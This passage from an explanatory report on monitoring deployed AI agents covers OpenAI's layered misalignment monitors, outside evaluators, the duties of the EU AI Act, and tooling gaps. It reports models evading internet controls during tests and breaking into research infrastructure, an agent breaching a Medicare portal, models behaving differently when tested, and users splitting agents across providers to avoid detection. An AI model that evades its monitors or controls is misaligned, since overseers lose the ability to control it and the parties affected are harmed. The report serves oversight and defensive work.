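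Chan and colleagues add that a user can build one agent from several providers' parts, with each provider seeing too little to recognise what the whole agent is doing. A malicious user could do this to avoid detection. Voluntary identifiers won't help against such a user, so monitoring falls to the providers of the tools the agent needs.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

The refund example is simple because only one party runs an agent. Suppose the courier also has an agent, which handles claims for damaged parcels. The shop's agent asks whether the courier accepts the claim for the kettle. The courier's agent replies "claim accepted", meaning it has received the form. The shop's agent takes this as a promise to pay and refunds the customer. Both agents have completed their tasks, and both companies' traces look normal. Only someone who has both traces and knows what each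 company means by "accepted" can see the fault.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a framework for such cases, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. It has three tiers, based on the minimum amount of common governance that the interacting agents can be assumed to share:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | What the shop can do about a fault |
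|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | The refund agent and the group's repairs agent | Inspect, change or stop any agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an environment with agreed rules | The shop's and the courier's agents on a common claims platform | Stop its own agent, and use the agreed rules to get help with the other |
| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole | A customer's personal assistant that contacts the refund agent over the internet | Stop its own agent and limit what it accepts from strangers |

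As a deployment moves from one tier to the next, the shop can fix less on its own and depends more on shared agreements and public infrastructure. This main conclusion comes from the framework, but the examples are additions. Organisations in a shared environment can also have conflicting incentives. If the courier pays for parcels it admits damaging, it may be slow to hand over traces that prove it was at fault.

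Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to work out which tier a system belongs to before deciding whether to deploy it. For the claims platform, the shop should agree in advance on a shared identifier for each claim, the meaning of each status message, how long both sides keep their records, how quickly each must answer questions after an incident, and who can suspend the connection. OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers can link spans across two companies' systems, but only if both companies pass the identifiers on and share the relevant parts of their traces.

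The framework is based on current evidence and consultations with practitioners. It doesn't measure how much any arrangement reduces failures, so it is more useful for finding gaps in responsibility than for choosing between two designs that have no such gaps.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

One large example of central oversight is inside an AI company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October 29, describes how OpenAI monitors its internal agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intended. The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

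- Layer 0 uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it runs.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer based on a language model.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

Probes need access to a model's internals, so a deployer that rents a closed model can't add them itself. It could still apply the general idea by running a check that takes little compute on every session and examining only the suspicious ones more closely. In the earlier example with rare failures, only 8.3% of the judge's flags were correct. If a second check with the same error rates reviewed each flagged session, about 62% of the sessions flagged by both would be bad, but 95 of the 500 bad sessions would be missed instead of 50. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if similar models run both.

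OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in the system's coverage as it was on July 21.

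An incident in July 2026 shows why a company might want such a system to cover everything. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Agents had already been using an internal software repository to communicate with each other in May, and had caused an outage there in early July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, safeguards used in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off for the tests to measure the models' full capabilities.

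OpenAI responded partly by centralising its incident response and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A company where each research team had its own stop procedure would struggle to match that. But the incident report concludes that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation should be independent of one another. A central team can run several controls, as long as one failure or stolen password can't disable them all.

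OpenAI is describing its own system in these accounts and has an interest in presenting it well. It also controls the models, the machines and the harness, which few deployers do. The retail group can learn from the layers and the stop procedure, but it would still need the product teams to decide whether a refund was correct.

### Outside assessors at AI laboratories

A company that monitors itself can overlook problems or keep quiet about them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers also miss a lot if they see only the finished model shortly before its release. Serious problems can occur while a company uses a model internally, and the risk depends partly on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.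 Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo isn't neutral, since it was seeking such a role and offers a monitoring tool.

Anthropic promised this kind of access before OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, did so on September 12, 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* said six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

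On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot programme: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms that two of them published give an idea of how it works:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception |
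| Staff | Six people | Staff that OpenAI has approved |
| Openness about limits | Can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work | Will report which access OpenAI granted and refused |

Apollo's team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

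The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because the July incident mainly involved such a model. If Transluce finds a similar problem, the committee will know, but the public and the companies at risk may not.

Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One of them, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal messages. Employees often know about problems that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator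 Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they had less access than Altman had pledged.

The assessors' reports are still to come, so nobody can yet say how much the programme adds to internal monitoring. Its outside assessors also visit only periodically, so they can't replace a team that watches the agents every day. A deployer that hires an outside auditor should give it the same right the pilot's assessors have to state publicly what access they were refused. Otherwise, when an audit reports no problems, readers can't tell whether the auditor checked thoroughly or was denied access.

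### Telling the people affected

Good monitoring inside one organisation doesn't help others if the organisation keeps the results to itself. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

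The operator of a portal like this is in a similar position to a tool provider. It has a record of the requests it received, but not of the agent's instructions or reasoning, and it may not even be able to tell from its log that an AI agent was involved. An agent identifier could help with ordinary requests, but an agent getting around security controls may also send requests without one. The operator therefore depends on the organisation running the agent to contact it.

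The shop can prepare for this by keeping a contact for every outside service its agent uses and a deadline for reporting incidents to each one. The deadline should run from when somebody first suspects a problem. If the shop waits until it has found the cause, the payment service may spend weeks accepting faulty refunds that it could have blocked.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility in a broadly federated way, giving separate duties to those who supply a system and those who use it. Its main monitoring rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. The refund agent would normally fall outside this category, but a tool the retail group uses to sort job applications would probably fall within it.

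The Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and uses the tool itself is therefore both provider and deployer.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider | The system must be able to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime |
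| Keeping logs | Provider and deployer | Each must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| Monitoring in use | Deployer | It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend use and notify the provider and authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it |
| Post-market monitoring | Provider | It must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
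| Incident reports | Provider, with immediate notice from the deployer | It must report a serious incident to the authorities within a fixed time |

Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

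Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has since amended the timetable. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028. Post-market monitoring and incident reporting under these rules apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they follow the same dates.

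Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026.

The Act requires deployers to monitor their systems but doesn't specify whether a central team or each product team should do it. It also doesn't require them to log every word. The shop keeps its span trees for six months, which would meet the minimum for a high-risk system if the trees contain the required events. But it keeps message text for 30 days, which could be too short if a team needs that text to work out whether an incident is serious.

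## What current monitoring tools cannot do

Even when a company has decided who does the monitoring, its tools may not record what those people need. Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 describe the tools' limitations.

### Four surveys of the gaps

The broadest survey comes from NIST, which numbered it AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 attendees from companies, universities and other organisations. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers released by June 2025. This produced six categories of monitoring:

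| Category | What it asks | Main difficulties reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to compare with, unclear baselines, decline that is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines, costs beyond computing |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how they change their behaviour |
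| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Changing rules, little tracking of broken terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No agreed measures of benefit, harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Some difficulties apply to every category. Participants lacked trusted guidelines, had no established way to share incidents, and could not see how other companies' applications used their data. Monitoring was expensive, and qualified staff were hard to hire. Employers also can't monitor employees' use of AI through personal accounts.

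Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which have received too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. These labels are used loosely. For example, NIST's *New Report*, a summary released on March 9, 2026, lists detecting deceptive behaviour as a gap, while the full report calls it a barrier.

The report also lists open questions. Who should monitor, and who should fix what they find? Should riskier uses get more monitoring? How often should monitoring happen, and should a schedule or an event trigger it? How does monitoring differ from an audit? How should people and automatic checks share the work? The report doesn't measure how common each problem is, and its quotations come from notes because NIST did not record the workshops.

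*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on what teams record, based on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Most of the systems made predictions, such as whether a transaction was fraudulent, and were not agents. Six of the seven groups tracked their model's predictions over time, but only four tracked what happened afterwards. Five had no systematic map of how data moved through their systems. One team spent two weeks tracing a fault to a changed setting.

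*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, April 2026) compares five research projects and arranges them in layers: the model's internals, its stated confidence, its behaviour, the operator's metrics, and the hardware. The review concludes that no existing system connects signals across these layers. That is a broad claim to base on only five projects and Sisodia's own tool.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a November review, screened 6,860 search results, followed citations, and kept 94 sources. Of these, 37 were academic and 57 came from elsewhere, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. The review divided a system into five parts: data preparation, model, agent, servers, and the application with its business results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. The review left out sources whose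 terms restrict research or comparisons with competitors, so it may have missed some commercial tools.

### Agreement between the surveys, and what has changed

All four surveys describe tools that cover parts of a system separately. NIST's workshops, the focus groups and the November review also report that correct answers often arrive late or never, and that the division of responsibility between teams is unclear. Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and diagnosis. The problems mentioned most in their sources were locating a cause among connected components (31 sources) and organisational or skill gaps (30).

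The NIST and focus-group evidence predates the tools of 2026. Since then, OpenTelemetry has extended its common names for agents' steps, though they are still unfinished, and Anthropic has begun exporting traces to its customers, so scattered logs are probably a smaller problem for a new application than they were for the workshop participants. Outside assessors now work inside some AI companies, which partly addresses the complaint that outside evaluations were often one-offs. The November review still reports shortages of correct answers, staff and agreed methods.

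### What present tools do

Wang, Pei and colleagues compared 17 tools in their survey of agent operations. All 17 record logs and traces, and 15 report costs. The survey lists document retrieval metrics for only two, but Naveed and colleagues describe retrieval checks in a third tool on the same list. A buyer should therefore check such comparisons against the current product.

Most tools belong to one or more of these families:

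| Family | What it does | What it would show about the wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Records model calls, tool calls, times and costs | Seven successful steps |
| Evaluation | Scores output with rules, model judges or people, and stores test sets | A flag, if the check compares the complaint with the payment |
| Prompt and experiment management | Stores versions and compares their results | Whether wrong refunds began after a prompt edit |
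| Gateway | Relays model calls, and may reuse answers or switch to another model after a failure | The order number in the output, but not the payment itself |
| Guardrail | Blocks or masks output that breaks a rule | Nothing, because the rules allowed the refund |
| General monitoring | Collects errors, response times and server metrics | A healthy service |

Operating-system recorders such as AgentSight also track files, programs and network connections. Wang, Pei and colleagues argue that most current tools can monitor an agent but give too little help in finding the cause of a problem or restoring a good state.

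### Following a task across agents and companies

An agent's logs may not show which task an action was part of. Suppose a manager asks one agent to write a report on damaged deliveries and, the same afternoon, to refund the customers on a list. The agent reads order records for both tasks, starts helper agents and repeats failed calls. The next day, somebody notices that the agent shared a customer's address with the courier. The logs show when it did so and that it had permission, but not whether it was working on the report or the refunds.

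Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call each such task a delegation, meaning authority that a person gives an agent and that can outlast a single run. They prove that ordinary records can't always show which actions belonged to which delegation:

1. Take a record that contains each action, its details, and the links between causes and effects, but no field for the delegation.
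2. Divide the actions between two delegations in any way.
3. Now divide them differently. The record stays exactly the same, because nothing in it depends on the division.
4. The record alone therefore can't reveal which division is correct.

With six actions, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide them so that each delegation has at least one. The proof assumes that no other detail reveals the correct division. In practice, an order number that appears on only one of the manager's lists could rule out many of the 62.

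Trace identifiers don't reliably show which delegation authorized an action, because they track cause and effect rather than authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that one delegation can produce several traces, and that one trace can contain work for several delegations. Session identifiers also fail when helper agents or retries start new sessions.

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway between the agent and its tools. It creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to a verified person or service, and attaches it to every tool call. A helper agent's delegation gets its own identifier, linked to its parent. The gateway also translates different tools' operations into a few common verbs, such as "read" and "share". If the identifier is missing, the gateway writes "unknown", because otherwise an action that nobody delegated would look the same as one whose identifier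 was lost.

Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of only 6% of each delegation's actions in simulated work with many parallel steps, and 4% in work with many repeated attempts. It recovered all of them in a test with helper agents, but only because that simulation happened to put each delegation in one trace. The gateway recovered every action it covered, which follows from its design, but the simulation sent only 80% of tool calls through it.

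In a small deployment with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Both researchers expect higher overhead at production scale. They work for Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco.

An agent's work can also continue through files after its trace ends. In a planned test for *Agent-Warden* (2026), an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and a separate program tried to read it tens of seconds after the agent had finished. The file carried no trace identifier, but a recorder in the operating system's kernel had marked it and could link the two programs. *ExecWeave* (2026) also records how strong the evidence for each link is, so an investigator can distinguish links based on a shared identifier from those guessed from timing.

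None of these tools can make another company, such as the courier, keep an identifier or share its records. *AOS* recommends sending only short identifiers and keeping sensitive details in protected storage.

### Linking stated reasoning to actual effects

Suppose the refund agent writes "The kettle is broken, so I will refund it" and then refunds order 1047. A trace can store both the sentence and the refund without recording which order "it" meant. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence through an agent's work, lists the reasons for tool calls and changes in outside systems among what established formats don't fully capture.

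Software could close much of this gap. The harness could require the agent to name the item in every payment request, compare that name with the order record, and block the payment if the two don't match.

It's harder to show that an agent's written reasoning produced its action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved state is not generally enough to reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully, so the application should record the reasoning as structured data during the run. But this records only what the model wrote, and an engineer would need replays to test whether that reasoning produced the action.

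Written reasoning is still useful. In an OpenAI study that Sisodia describes, monitors that read models' reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only actions, in nearly all settings. Another study in the same review used probes to read simple facts from a model's internal numbers. Under attacks such as hidden instructions, these facts were more faithful than the model's output. A deployer that rents a closed model can't use probes and may not receive the full reasoning.

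### Tracking the contents of long-term memory

Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, but an entry in its AI agent's memory still contains the old period. A trace may show that the agent read its memory before refunding a late return. To repair the damage, an engineer also needs to know what the entry contained at that moment, which run wrote it, and which other runs have read it since.

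Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a coding system that stores each intermediate version and its test results in Git, a common program for tracking changes to files. The shop could do the same for memory by keeping old versions of each entry, recording the source of every change, and saving the version number with each run that reads the entry. One query would then find all the customers whose refunds relied on the wrong period.

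The harness also has to record when the agent combines entries. If the agent merges the mistaken entry "returns within 30 days" into a longer note on store policy, deleting the original entry leaves the mistake in the note. A customer's deletion request also has to cover old versions of entries.

Version records help only if somebody connects them to the failures. One focus-group participant told Leest and colleagues that the team tracked its configuration versions but did not automatically compare them with sudden shifts in the data. A simple improvement would be to mark every change to memory, prompts and settings on a chart of failures.

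### Connecting output to later outcomes

Linking a refund to a later dispute is ordinary database work, but showing that the agent changed customers' behaviour is much harder, because prices, holidays and competitors affect it too. In the November review, ten sources reported difficulty linking technical measures to business results, and only three offered any help with it.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent makes customers more likely to buy again within 90 days. It randomly sends half of them to the agent and half to staff. To detect a rise from 30% to 31%, it needs

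7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2139) / 0.01² ≈ 33,200

customers in each group, with the same error rates as in the earlier drift calculation. At 1,000 customers a day, this takes about 66 days, plus 90 days to see whether the last ones return. By then the shop may have changed the agent's model or prompt several times.

The agent's own decisions can also prevent the team from learning the outcome. If it refuses a refund, the shop may never learn whether the item was damaged. Some teams in the focus groups dealt with this by not acting on the model's predictions in a small share of cases. The shop could similarly have staff investigate a random sample of requests before the agent's refusal takes effect. Regulations or business risk kept other teams from doing this, and one team had no place in its product to ask customers for feedback.

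### Recording uncertainty

A NIST workshop participant called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". If reviewers find two bad sessions among 400, a dashboard might show a failure rate of 0.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%, so a rate of 1% the next week would be weak evidence that the application had got worse. Software can easily display the sample size and the interval. Errors by the reviewers or a model judge would widen the range further.

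The model's uncertainty is harder to record. An agent that was almost equally likely to choose either order can leave the same trace as one that was nearly certain. The harness could prompt the model for a confidence score, but the score is useful only if it matches the model's accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Sisodia describes a training method from MIT that rewards a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. If the model states confidence *q*, and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

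*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

When a model states confidence *q* and its true chance of being correct is *p*, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The penalty is smallest when the model states its true chance of being correct (*q* = *p*). On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3, with no loss of accuracy.

A deployer can't retrain a closed model this way, but it can still compare the scores with labelled sessions and, if they prove informative, send low-confidence refunds to staff.

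### Knowing whether a monitor still works

If a judge's flag rate falls from 5% to 1%, the agent may have improved, the provider may have changed the judge's model, or a renamed field may have left the judge with empty payment records. The dashboard would show the same drop in all three cases.

Buyers have little published evidence to help them choose a reliable monitor. The November review included 78 sources that presented a method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine tested monitoring in live production. Some vendors instead reported how many teams used their product, which doesn't show how many failures it catches.

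Checks can also stop working over time. Teams in the focus groups had decision thresholds that became outdated when the model improved. One team reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as an increase in missing data along with a shift in predictions. This approach could miss a fault that affects only one signal.

Planting faults shows whether a check still catches known problems, but not how many unknown ones it misses. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even well-planted faults may give misleading results.

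### Which gaps better software could close

| Gap | What better software could do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks across agents and companies | Label every tool call with its delegation | Shared standards, and partners that follow them |
| Reasoning and effects | Compare the stated item with the order paid | The provider's access to full reasoning and model internals |
| Long-term memory | Keep versions and list every run that read them | Staff to decide which entries are wrong |
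| Later outcomes | Join sessions to disputes and repeat purchases | Time, and staff to run a fair comparison |
| Uncertainty | Show sample sizes and intervals | Staff to label sessions, and confidence data from the provider |
| Failing monitors | Report missing data and run planted faults | Staff to respond, and shared tests for comparing tools |

Tool makers have concentrated on problems that software can solve. In the November review by Naveed and colleagues, 18 sources addressed the measurement of drift, although only nine reported it as a challenge. Thirty sources reported organisational and skill gaps, but only ten addressed them. Nine reported a lack of monitoring standards, and two addressed it. The counts of addressed challenges overstate the tools' coverage, because the reviewers counted a challenge as addressed if a source dealt with any part of it.

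### Whether general software tools already suffice

An experienced software engineer might object that most of this is old work under a new name. Programmers have traced requests across services for well over a decade, and version control and audit logs are older. OpenTelemetry can carry any label a developer adds. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that useful methods may already exist in research that isn't called AI monitoring.

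The examples support much of this argument. An idempotency key prevents a double refund, a clear date format prevents the misreading in the grinder case, and a database can keep every version of a memory entry. Even the medical scheduling agent, which cancelled an appointment before finding a new one, could have been stopped by a few lines of code requiring a confirmed new appointment before any cancellation. The logs looked normal only because nobody had written that rule.

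Careful use of ordinary tools isn't enough for other examples. No simple rule can classify every possible expense as a conference activity or a sightseeing tour. Detecting the wrong refund requires matching "the thing that came on Friday" to an order. A person or another model has to interpret the words, and either can be wrong. OpenTelemetry could carry a delegation label between the shop and the courier, but it wouldn't determine who may create one or what the courier means by "accepted". It also can't reveal a change that a model provider doesn't disclose.

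General monitoring tools are a good foundation, and a company that already has them may not need a separate AI monitoring product. It still has to define what a correct result is, pay people to check samples, and get information from its partners and providers.

### A checklist for judging a monitoring set-up

A list of features won't show whether a set-up works, so an assessor should ask the team to do the following:

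1. Take a random refund from last month and find the customer's request, the exact model input, the payment and the person or rule that authorised it.
2. Pick a memory entry and list the run that wrote it and every run that has read it.
3. Show the sample size and interval behind the main quality figure.
4. Give the model judge's catch rate and false-flag rate for the current version of the agent.
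5. Show which sessions from three months ago led to complaints, reversals or disputes.
6. Plant a fault in a test copy and time how long the alert takes to reach the person on duty.
7. Disconnect a data source in the test copy and confirm that its checks report "not checked".
8. List the actions that bypass the recording tools, and the facts that only a provider or partner knows.
9. Name the person who can stop the agent tonight, and have that person stop the test copy.
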